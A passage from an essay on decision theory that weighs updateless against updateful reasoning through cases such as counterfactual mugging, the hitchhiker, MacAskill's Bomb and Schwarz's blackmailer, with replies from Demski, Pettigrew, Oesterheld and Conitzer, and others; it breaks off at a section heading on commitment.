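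If John sees a red light and does not pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. In a variant that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate, he is only about 87% confident if he pays. If John follows evidential decision theory and dreads torture, he therefore pays, although nothing he does can affect the coin. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as everyone else and end up with less money.

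Isaacs and Levinstein blame evidential reasoning, and a causal agent would keep its dollar. But an updateless evidential agent would keep it too, because under the prior the chance of torture is one half whatever John's policy is, and a policy of paying only adds a cost. So an agent makes the mistake only if it both reasons evidentially and updates. For someone already convinced that the evidential connection between acts and outcomes is the right one, this is a reason to be updateless that does not depend on a being like Omega.

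### Whether the predictors are fair

The other usual reply, which Schwarz gives in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. There must be some limit on which cases count against a decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that pays agents just for using the rival. If an inspector read every agent's source code and fined the updateless ones $1,000, updateless agents would lose money whatever they did, and nobody would think this showed anything about rational choice.

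Unlike this inspector, Omega and the researcher respond only to what the agent would do, not to how it reaches its decision. An agent that updates in the ordinary way but leaves the $1,000 behind out of moral scruple would find a million dollars in the other box. Abram Demski's *coherent care*, an essay defending updateless reasoning, builds this restriction into the definition of a decision problem. The problem may depend on what the agent's procedure would do in various situations, including ones that never arise, but not on the source code itself.

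Demski adds a condition that he calls calibration, on which an agent's expectations must match what really happens when that agent is put into the problem. It seems wrong to describe a situation falsely to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly. But he finds two reasonable ways of making the condition precise:

- On the looser version, the predictor may consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the agent never sees one. Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging are then fair tests, and an updateless agent does best in both.
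- On the stricter version, an agent in the predictor's hypothetical must know that it might be hypothetical. An updateful agent then has the information it needs to choose well.

Demski prefers the looser version because it covers more problems. This preference is reasonable but not required, and an updateful theorist who insists on the stricter version can deny that the usual cases are fair.

Neal (2026) uses a similar idea to defend causal decision theory in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that present-day predictors could use statistical patterns to forecast people's choices well enough for evidential and causal theories to disagree, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect forecasts would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person making the choice can't tell whether they are the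 original or the simulation. A causal agent in this position should take one box, because if it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

If Neal is right, the largest sums in the argument are harder to extract than they seem. An agent that sees the virus released might be part of the researcher's forecast, in which case refusing would prevent the real release. Soares and Fallenstein remark that the updateless agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus. But Neal's reasoning does not protect an agent against an ordinary, moderately accurate predictor. The researcher needs to be only 60% accurate, and the driver can predict what the hitchhiker will do without simulating anybody.

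Some problems that satisfy Demski's restriction also punish updateless agents. Suppose an impostor poses as Omega, never tosses a coin, and asks everyone for $100. An updateful agent always refuses and loses nothing. An updateless agent that cannot tell the two apart, and that gives the impostor a prior probability of f, values a policy of paying at

(1 − f) × $4,950 − f × $100

This is positive as long as f is below about 98%. If there are no real Omegas, an agent whose prior puts f below that threshold hands over $100 to every impostor it meets. Impostors then have as good a reason to look for such agents as blackmailers have to look for updateful ones. Nesov excludes this possibility by stipulating that the agent knows Omega is honest.

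An updateless theorist can answer that the agent's prior is at fault, since an agent that gave impostors the right probability would refuse. Demski accepts that this answer has a drawback. For each problem that meets his looser condition, some updateless procedure does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them, because the problem does not specify which prior to use. Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on their observations, since a policy selector can always choose the policy of doing whatever the other agent would do. This is true if one measures performance by the policy selector's own prior, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy selector will do better in the actual world.

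### Pettigrew's objection

Even if the cases are fair and the agent does lose money in them, the agent may not be irrational. Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that exploitability does not imply irrationality. He is mainly concerned with people whose values change. For example, a friend has a spare ticket to *Hamilton* and another to *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket instead of taking the other one for free. By the afternoon your preference has reversed, so you pay a little more to swap and end up with the ticket you could have had for free.

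Pettigrew denies that this shows anything wrong with your preferences. You had no particular reason to expect such a pair of offers, and no other set of preferences would have served you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have done better here, but if the friend had made only one offer, you would have made a worse choice according to your actual morning preferences.

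He makes the same point about a person who is 90% confident that someone called Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. This person will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and will accept £4 for a promise to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together the two bets lose at least £5, whatever Andi's height. But a person who was 70% confident that Andi is under five feet, if offered only the £9 bet, would have turned it down and missed a £1 profit if Andi is under five feet. It is irrational to choose an option that is sure to leave you worse off than another, but having those degrees of belief is not such a choice.

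Pettigrew thinks the argument can be repaired for degrees of belief. If a person's probabilities break the axioms, some alternative probabilities do better in every possible state of the world, on average over all the bets the person might face. He thinks the argument cannot be repaired in this way for changing preferences, because there is no fixed set of values by which to score the results.

Unlike Pettigrew's theatregoer, an updateful agent wants money from beginning to end, and only its probabilities change. This gives a fixed standard for scoring its results, so one can try to repair the argument. With perfect predictors, the repair works fairly well for the threat and the transparent boxes. A policy of refusing the researcher is better by $100 million whatever else is true, and a policy of leaving the $1,000 is better by $999,000. In counterfactual mugging, however, paying is better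 only if the coin lands heads, so the repair relies on the prior that the updateful agent has given up.

Pettigrew's other point, that people have little reason to expect the situations in which they are exploitable, also applies to some cases more than others. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer a similar objection by observing that anyone who profits from an agent's loss has an incentive to bring the situation about. The researcher has such an incentive. Omega doesn't, because she loses an average of $4,950 to every agent that would pay her. It is therefore easier to dismiss counterfactual mugging as something that will never happen than to dismiss the threat on the same grounds.

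Pettigrew's objection still limits the conclusion. Even if giving in to the researcher were a mistake, this would not show that choosing by one's posterior is a bad general rule. To show that, one would have to weigh this case against cases where the alternative does worse, such as a meeting with an impostor.

### Losing money without learning anything

The last step of the argument is that these losses come from choosing afresh after new information. But Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a causal agent that loses money even though it learns nothing before it chooses. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize its choice.

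A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy nothing, the first box, or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box contains money with probability one half or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50 and costs $1, so the agent buys a box.

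But the seller has probably predicted whichever box the agent buys. The chosen box has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than the agent pays. The agent will agree with this calculation as soon as it has paid. An evidential agent expects this loss beforehand and buys neither box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then convert the expected loss into a sure one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. A causal agent knows on Monday that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have declined both offers and lost nothing. Between Monday and Tuesday it observes nothing relevant and loses no influence over the boxes, so the usual excuse for dynamic inconsistency does not apply.

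This is especially awkward for causal theorists. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses Ahmed's principle that one should not choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. This principle captures the simplest argument for two-boxing. Ahmed argues that whatever supports it also supports a version for sequences of choices. An agent that pays on Monday violates the sequential version, because declining twice is certain to be 20 cents better.

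The case does not need a very good predictor. If the seller guesses the buyer's choice of box with only 55% accuracy, she can still profit by putting between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she expects the buyer not to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, had reportedly won 61% more than it lost, which suggests that people are predictable enough.

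Causal theorists have several replies. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that a causal agent should evaluate the boxes by the probabilities it held before it began to deliberate. He thinks an act must still look best at the time of choice. As soon as the agent leans towards one box, the other looks better, so it cannot rationally settle on either and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent expects a profit and does better than an evidential agent. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks that either buying nothing is best or there is no rational advice to give. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this type of reply and object that a decision theory should also work for predictable agents, such as a computer program whose code the seller knows. They suggest instead that a causal agent might use several probability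 distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it, which would lead the agent to buy nothing. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causal theorists in a closely related case by appealing to risk aversion.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. The predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a debt of $100 in the box before it. If the agent does not swap, it should expect the next box to contain $100, so swapping would have been better by $40. If it swaps, it should expect that the box it gave up held the debt, so swapping was again better by $40. A causal agent therefore swaps and loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps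 its box and breaks even. Schwarz replies with a version of the fairness objection, arguing that the predictor has put the debt in the first box taken by causal agents and nothing in the first box taken by evidential ones.

Neither of these losses depends on updating. An updateful evidential agent avoids both. For the $1 boxes, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal agent that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This agent keeps its 20 cents but still loses an average of 25 cents if the seller offers the boxes without any earlier decision. The updateless causal agent defined by MacDermott and colleagues would buy neither box, but, as in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, this improvement comes entirely from evaluating the policy instead of the act.

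Being updateless is sometimes not enough, either. Soares and Fallenstein alter the story of the virus so that the researcher forecasts the program's behaviour from a copy of its original source code. The program can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. A causal agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because this wouldn't affect what the copy does. If it is certain the threat is coming, it would even pay up to about $49 million to avoid being rewritten, since a program that refuses loses $150 million instead of $100 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless causal agent still gives in. To refuse, it has to recognise that the copy will reach the same decision.

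One can test whether updating is responsible for a loss by changing only that feature of the agent. In the contract, blindfold and original threat cases, an agent that doesn't update and evaluates its policy by the prior keeps its money. This is good evidence that updating contributes to those losses. It is weaker evidence that updating is a defect, because a free contract would prevent the losses just as well. The need for a contract shows only that the agent will later choose differently than it now wants to. Whether that later choice is a mistake depends on whether an act is rational because the best policy prescribes it.

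## Whether the best policy makes the act rational

An updateful theorist can accept every figure given so far and still deny that paying is rational. Paying the driver is the better policy by $979,010 before the rescue, but once in town, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. To show that the act is rational, an updateless theorist needs the further premise that an act is rational if the policy that is best by the prior prescribes it for what the agent has observed.

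This premise is harmless in most decisions, because the best policy prescribes the act that looks best after updating. It needs defending only when the best policy prescribes a different act.

Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to supply the million, and many of them came to agree that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent. But an argument for committing beforehand doesn't show what people should do if they have made no commitment.

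In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points to a parallel in ethics with rule-consequentialism, on which the right rules are those with the best consequences and an act is right if it conforms to them. Such a theory can approve an act that does less good than the alternatives. An updateless theory judges acts by the best policy, much as rule-consequentialism judges them by the best rules, and a critic who thinks that acts should be judged by their own results will want a justification for doing so.

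### Rational irrationality

Parfit thought that a rational disposition could lead to irrational acts, which he called rational irrationality. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make what the man says under its influence rational.

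On this view, a hitchhiker would be rational to make himself someone who pays, but would then act irrationally by paying. MacAskill accepts the verdict but dislikes the label, because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He would say that the act is irrational but results from a disposition that is rational to have.

The drug in Parfit's example may be a poor model for the hitchhiker, though. The man who takes it can no longer respond to reasons, so the drug works like a binding contract. An updateless agent in town is thinking clearly and could keep the money, but it pays because it understands why paying is the better policy. Parfit's example shows that a good disposition can produce irrational acts, but not that acting on one is irrational when the agent knows what makes it good.

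### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who always does what is best for itself at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to keep them. If people can see each other's dispositions, they will make agreements with constrained maximisers and avoid straightforward ones. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisation is the rational disposition to have, and that the acts that express it are therefore rational too.

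Greene restates the idea without mentioning dispositions, as the claim that an agent should do A now if A is part of a plan that would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time. This leaves open which earlier time counts. The best plan is to pay before the driver makes his forecast but to refuse a minute after it, so the proposal supports paying only if it evaluates plans from a moment before the forecast. Gauthier's principle gives no reason to evaluate them from then.

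An act also doesn't seem to be rational just because the state of mind that led to it was. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the person is then free not to drink. The intention is well worth having at midnight, but drinking the toxin afterwards achieves nothing.

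Greene gives the standard advice to acquire the intention if possible and discard it after midnight. He contrasts Kavka's version with one in which the billionaire reliably predicts who will drink and pays only those people. Anyone who would discard the intention is unlikely to be paid in the second version, so the advice has a drawback there that it doesn't have in Kavka's.

Choosing policies by the prior handles this difference without any principle about inheritance. In Kavka's version, an agent that can control its intentions has the option of intending to drink at midnight and changing its mind in the morning, which earns the million for nothing. In the predictive version, no policy reliably earns the money without drinking. (Whether anyone can intend to do something they expect to have no reason to do is a separate puzzle, and the one that interested Kavka.)

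### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) ties the act to a decision the agent actually made. Resolute choosers resolve to follow the plan they see is best, and later act on that resolve. McClennen wanted an account of rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability", and resolute choice provides one in the hitchhiker case. The agent in the desert sees that paying is the best plan, resolves to pay, and does so in town.

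This gives a definite answer to the question Gauthier left open, since the relevant time is when the agent made its resolution. It also fits the ordinary thought that a person can have reason to stick to a decision. But the theory doesn't help an agent that had no chance to resolve anything. Greene points out that in the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the prediction after the predictor has made it. A resolute chooser then takes both boxes, and it refuses to pay in Nesov's counterfactual mugging for the same reason.

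McClennen mentioned in a note that one might instead ask what the agent would have resolved if it had considered the matter earlier, but he didn't develop this idea. Asking this question brings the theory much closer to updatelessness. The theory also loses some of its appeal, because the agent can no longer say that it is keeping to a decision it made.

### Meacham's proposal

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a hypothetical version of this kind through a dispute about commitment. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this defence. Greene, who makes a similar objection, observes that a hitchhiker with enough charm to talk any driver into giving him a lift would also escape disaster. It doesn't follow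 that a lack of charm is to blame when other hitchhikers die in the desert. People who lack a special ability still need advice about what to do.

According to Greene's account, Meacham formulated an alternative called cohesive decision theory, without explicitly endorsing it. An agent should follow the comprehensive strategy that its initial credences favour. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem, and the initial credences are the probabilities the agent started with. The value of a strategy CS is

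CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, u is utility and ic is the initial credence function. The colon stands for whatever connection between strategies and worlds one prefers, so the theory has a causal version and an evidential one. This is essentially the updateless rule, with a comprehensive strategy for a policy and initial credences for the prior.

People rarely know what their initial credences were, so Meacham also gave a version that averages over the possibilities:

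CoEU(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)

Here cr is the agent's current credence about which initial credence function it had. Suppose an agent facing Omega is 70% confident that its initial probability for No-mega, the predictor who rewards refusers, was 0.2, and 30% confident that it was 0.5. The weighted average is 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.33, so the agent should pay. Current evidence thus affects the agent's estimate of its initial credences, but not the weight it gives to heads given that estimate.

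Greene objects that using initial credences changes the agent's information but not the time from which it evaluates plans. Newcomb problems cause trouble because the choice comes after the prediction, so he thinks the agent should evaluate plans from an earlier time. Forgetting does not achieve this, since a hitchhiker who forgets the date cannot rule out that he has already been rescued. Greene's own theory, inceptive maximisation, therefore recommends the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning.

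Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham all judge the act by something other than its expected results at the moment of choice. That seems attractive when the act costs $1,000 and the agent has just been rescued, but it is much harder to accept in a case that MacAskill devised.

### The Bomb case

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe, expects a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict its choices again.

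To apply the updateless rule, suppose that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note. Suppose also that the agent will take the Left box for free if it turns out to be empty. The two policies then give these results:

| On seeing the bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| Take Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, costs nothing |

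If D is the loss from burning to death, the expected losses are

- taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- taking Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is about a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Most people don't treat death as that bad, since they run a far greater risk of dying when they drive to a cheaper shop to save $100. An updateless agent with similar priorities adopts the policy of taking Left. If it then sees the bomb, it still takes Left and burns to death.

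An updateful agent that sees the bomb compares certain death with losing $100, and takes Right. MacAskill says that any plausible theory should agree, because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent doesn't need probabilities, so a theory of expected utility adds nothing. One objection is that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near certainty.

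Bomb breaks the same condition as the hitchhiker case, since the agent's policy affects the chance of seeing a bomb. The cases differ in who performs the unwelcome act. Almost every agent disposed to pay reaches town, pays $1,000, and is alive because of that disposition. Among a trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left, only about one sees a bomb, and that agent dies because of the policy and gains nothing from it. An updateless trading program is in a similar position if the researcher releases her virus by mistake.

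### How much it matters that the case is rare

The main defence of taking Left is that an agent with this policy almost never finds the bomb there. Abram Demski, whose remarks on a draft MacAskill discusses, makes this defence in a comment on MacAskill's post. He judges a choice by its expected utility under the prior that defines the decision problem, and by that standard taking Left is optimal. He thinks that complaining after seeing the bomb is like losing a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour and then calling the bet irrational.

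He also objects to how MacAskill states the problem. He argues that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents would reliably come to be in it. If a story starts with the bomb already in the box but includes an almost infallible predictor, anyone who takes Left was overwhelmingly unlikely to end up in that situation. Demski thinks we should count the likelier outcomes as well. If the story included only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, he would regard it as a completely different problem, whereas causal and evidential theorists would regard it as the same one.

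The comparison with a bet leaves out the fact that the agent looking at the bomb still has a choice. A gambler who has lost can only say that the bet was good and the result unlucky, but the agent can still pay $100 and live. If a casino let gamblers withdraw their stakes after seeing the dice, nobody would think they should leave the money on the table because the original odds were good. An updateless theorist will answer that a casino with such a rule would not offer the same odds. This is correct, but again it is only a reason to want to be the sort of gambler who doesn't withdraw.

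Game theorists often require a strategy to be best from every point in a game onwards, including points that the strategy makes very unlikely. Demski describes updateless decision theory for a single agent as the result of dropping this requirement and asking only that the strategy be best from the start. The less likely the agent is to reach a point, the less that point can count in choosing the strategy, but this probability doesn't change which act would be better for an agent who has reached it.

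Another of MacAskill's objections to Demski's standard is less successful. Suppose someone's prior was that they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but they have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill thinks that maximising expected utility by the prior would lead them to choose avocado. But a policy can depend on evidence, as it did with the urn, so it can prescribe hummus for anyone who finds that they like it better.

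### What the predictor forecast

Another commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the predictor learns only what the agent would do with an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. An agent with this policy sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, and then pays $100 to take Right. On this reading, updateless and updateful agents make the same choice.

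The note causes a further difficulty, because an agent could plan to do the opposite of whatever forecast it reports. If the predictor always left a truthful note about her forecast of the agent's real choice, she would always be wrong about this agent and could not have the record of accuracy that MacAskill gives her. The transparent boxes have the same problem, and the same repair works here. The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb with its note.

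Uncertainty about the set-up also favours taking Right. Let f be the prior probability that whoever arranged the boxes would have planted a bomb regardless of what the agent was going to do. Taking Left has an expected loss of at least f × D. If the agent values its life at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if f is below one in 100,000. A real person who saw a bomb and a note would hardly be that confident about a dead stranger's methods. An updateless person could therefore take Right in nearly any situation that resembled Bomb. This makes the theory less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the agent knows how the predictor works.

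### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 essay, denies that the agent knows for certain it will burn when it takes Left. The predictor simulated the agent, and the simulation saw the same things as the real agent, so an agent looking at the bomb can't know which of the two it is. If it is the simulation, taking Left hurts nobody and leads the predictor to put no bomb in Left.

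The essay supports this with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a coin and puts the agent to sleep in one of two white rooms, depending on the result. The agent wakes with no memory of how it got there and may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what the agent should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because the agent can't tell how the coin landed. According to the essay, counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega makes her forecast by simulating the agent, since a simulated Omega will also say that the coin landed tails.

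However, being unsure whether it is the simulation is not enough to justify the agent's taking Left. Suppose the agent expects to take Right, and the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Both will see a bomb, so the agent gives a probability of one half to being the simulation. If it holds that probability fixed, as a causal agent would, taking Left has an expected loss of D/2 and taking Right costs $100, so it should take Right, as it expected to. Only an agent already confident that it will take Left can conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would then hardly ever see a bomb.

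The essay avoids this result by adding that the agent is both of them, at different times, and must choose for both at once. *Notes on Can You Control the Past* (2022) defends the similar view that if an algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which instance is really you. On that view, the agent's choice determines what both do, and taking Left is better by almost $100. But this is how the functional theorist evaluates choices, so it can't independently support that way of evaluating them.

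A reader of the 2025 essay raised the simpler objection that the predictor might carefully analyse the agent's brain without simulating anything. An updateless agent would still take Left, because the policies have the same expected losses as before, but it would no longer have any reason to suspect that it is a simulation. The suspicion may help people see why the policy is a good one, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it, so MacAskill's complaint doesn't either.

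The discussion of simulations does reveal a disagreement about values. The commenter who asked what the simulated agent sees also described a selfish person who cares only about whoever he turns out to be. If he is the simulation, his choice has no effect on him, and if he is the real person, taking Left will kill him, so he should take Right. Dai's rule cannot represent this aim, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". A second commenter replied that even this person would want to commit, before opening his eyes, to taking Left. The first agreed, but could not see what to say to someone who had made no such commitment, unless this kind of selfishness is itself a mistake.

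### Schwarz's blackmailer

Schwarz argues against functional decision theory with a case of blackmail. A person has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will give in demands a single payment of $1, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such a demand. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since the victim has already received the demand.

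This verdict requires an even better predictor than it may appear to. Let ruin cost $1,000,000, and suppose that the blackmailer approaches everyone she expects to pay and is right with probability p. The expected losses are

- paying: p × $1
- refusing: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. At 99% accuracy, refusing would cost $10,000 on average to save 99 cents, so an updateless agent would pay. Refusal may therefore seem insane partly because we doubt that any blackmailer could be so reliable. Even without that doubt, Schwarz would tell the victim to pay, because he thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it.

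Schwarz doesn't present this as a refutation. He finds it insane to refuse to pay, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and he says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he disputes their claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better, because among people who face the demand, those who pay do better. A commenter objected that with a perfect predictor, no one who would refuse ever faces the demand, so Schwarz is comparing payers with an impossible case. Schwarz replied that his predictors can make mistakes. He accepts that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems arose.

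### Objections to functional dependence

Some other criticisms don't concern updating. In Schwarz's Procreation case, someone is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have lived. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. So it recommends having them, and he leads a worse life than a causal agent would. A reader commenting on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and says that a winning agent would have the children.

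An updateless causal agent would not have the children, because its policy does not causally affect what its father did. In Bomb, by contrast, its policy does cause the forecast. Procreation is therefore an objection to treating the father's choice as an output of the son's procedure, and an updateless theorist can avoid the objection by refusing to treat the choice that way.

The same is true of several of MacAskill's objections. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like the agent's procedure, so functional decision theory apparently recommends two-boxing against her. Yet the case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how she makes her predictions. One could also turn a mere physical cause, such as a lesion, into a predictor through many tiny changes, and at some point the theory's advice would suddenly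 reverse. And it may be indeterminate whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It computes the ordinary function if the sign means "positive" there, and a different one if it doesn't.

Demski replies that the advice of any theory that compares expected utilities must change abruptly somewhere, because a tiny change can make one option overtake another. He adds that a Scot's choice may have the same source as other Scots' choices, in which case supposing that this Scot chose differently means supposing that some of the others did too. He concedes that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output. Schwarz explains that this is difficult because, for a deterministic procedure, the supposition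 is mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood.

### Acts, characters and designs

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone should choose. In chess, for example, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better with rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria of rightness for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mostly by arguing that agents who use it end up richer, which looks like an argument about decision procedures.

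His alternative is to apply causal decision theory separately to everything, including acts, characters, rules and habits. The right one of each kind is the one with the best expected effects. One can then say that it is good to be someone who pays the driver, even though paying is the wrong act. This preserves most of the appeal of the updateless verdicts and explains why parents might want their children to be trustworthy.

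Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division of labour. They present their theory as a principle for action, and say that an agent can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly", without binding itself first. They also suggest that it would be strange for a parent to hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter in case she did worse by following it. MacAskill answers that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. If he could see into the closed box and his daughter could not, he would hope that she took both boxes. The old disagreement about information therefore arises again in the parent's case.

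Once the questions are separated, both sides can agree that it would be useful to be known as someone who ignores blackmail, and that anyone who can commit to this without much sacrifice should. They can also agree that the best design for an agent depends on its surroundings. Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. She would be wise not to build a functional agent in a world that punished such agents. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others and has enough pride to resent blackmail.

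A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds that academic philosophers already think the theory's followers are silly, and that a government could torture them. A reader gave the usual reply that such problems are unfair, since one can invent a world that penalizes the followers of any theory. In any case, these examples concern which design does best, and give no reason to think a particular act is irrational.

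There is still disagreement about whether the acts of the agents a theory of rational action would have us become must count as rational under that theory. Demski thinks they should. On this view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should prescribe the best acts. If causal and evidential theorists could choose a procedure for later use, they would often choose one that is then irrational by their own theories. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because a character and an act are different things with different effects. Demski's requirement that the best policy and the best act agree is attractive, but anyone who accepts it has to say that burning to death to save $100 in Bomb is the rational thing to do.

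Greene traces the difference to how people build theories of rationality. One approach starts with principles that seem undeniable, such as doing what is best in the present, and accepts whatever follows. The other, which he favours, counts decisions as rational if they reliably produce what the agent values, given its beliefs. He predicts that bad experiences will push people towards the second approach over time, if conditions are varied enough. Schwarz's example of the engineer suggests that people might instead acquire pride and a concern for others, and still choose as causal theorists do.

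Even agreeing to focus on results would not settle what to do about the bomb, because it leaves open whether to count everyone the predictor might have examined or only those who have seen a bomb. Neither Schwarz nor Demski has an argument for his own measure that the other must accept, and someone who has seen the bomb and wants to live has an obvious reason to prefer Schwarz's.

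## Commitment and other routes to the same behaviour

Someone can think it irrational to pay the driver once in town and still want to be the sort of person who gets the lift. The 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* examines what could lead such a person to act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. The person starts with ordinary causal or evidential views about choice, cares about how the world goes, and gives no special weight to whichever part of it they turn out to occupy.

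The post describes four possible motives. Someone might commit now to following the best policy later, care about worlds that did not happen, suspect that they are a predictor's simulation, or turn to updatelessness because every other theory seems worse. Any of these can lead someone to pay Omega, but they imply different choices for an agent that is "born into" the problem, with no chance to commit before it learns the bad news. Nesov's agent is in this position.

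### A general commitment

Nobody can foresee every predictor they might meet. But an agent that can bind itself can commit now to doing, in any later problem, whatever it would now want to commit to if it knew about that problem. Unlike a resolute chooser, it need not have thought about the problem beforehand. An updateful theory can recommend this commitment for its expected results, like any other act. If the agent thinks it has a one in a million chance of playing Omega's game, committing to pay is worth about half a cent, which is reason enough if the commitment is free.

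Writers on the subject call a causal agent that has committed itself "Son of CDT", and an evidential one "Son of EDT". Both will pay on tails if Omega tosses the coin and makes her forecast after the commitment, because they keep using the even odds they would have given the coin when they committed.

The commitment gives an agent born into the problem no reason to pay. By the time it can commit, it knows that the coin landed tails, so committing to pay would lose it $100. In one variant of the game, the coin was tossed a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green if it had landed heads. People who have always seen a blue sky have never had anything to gain by committing to pay Omega.

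### When the forecast comes before the commitment

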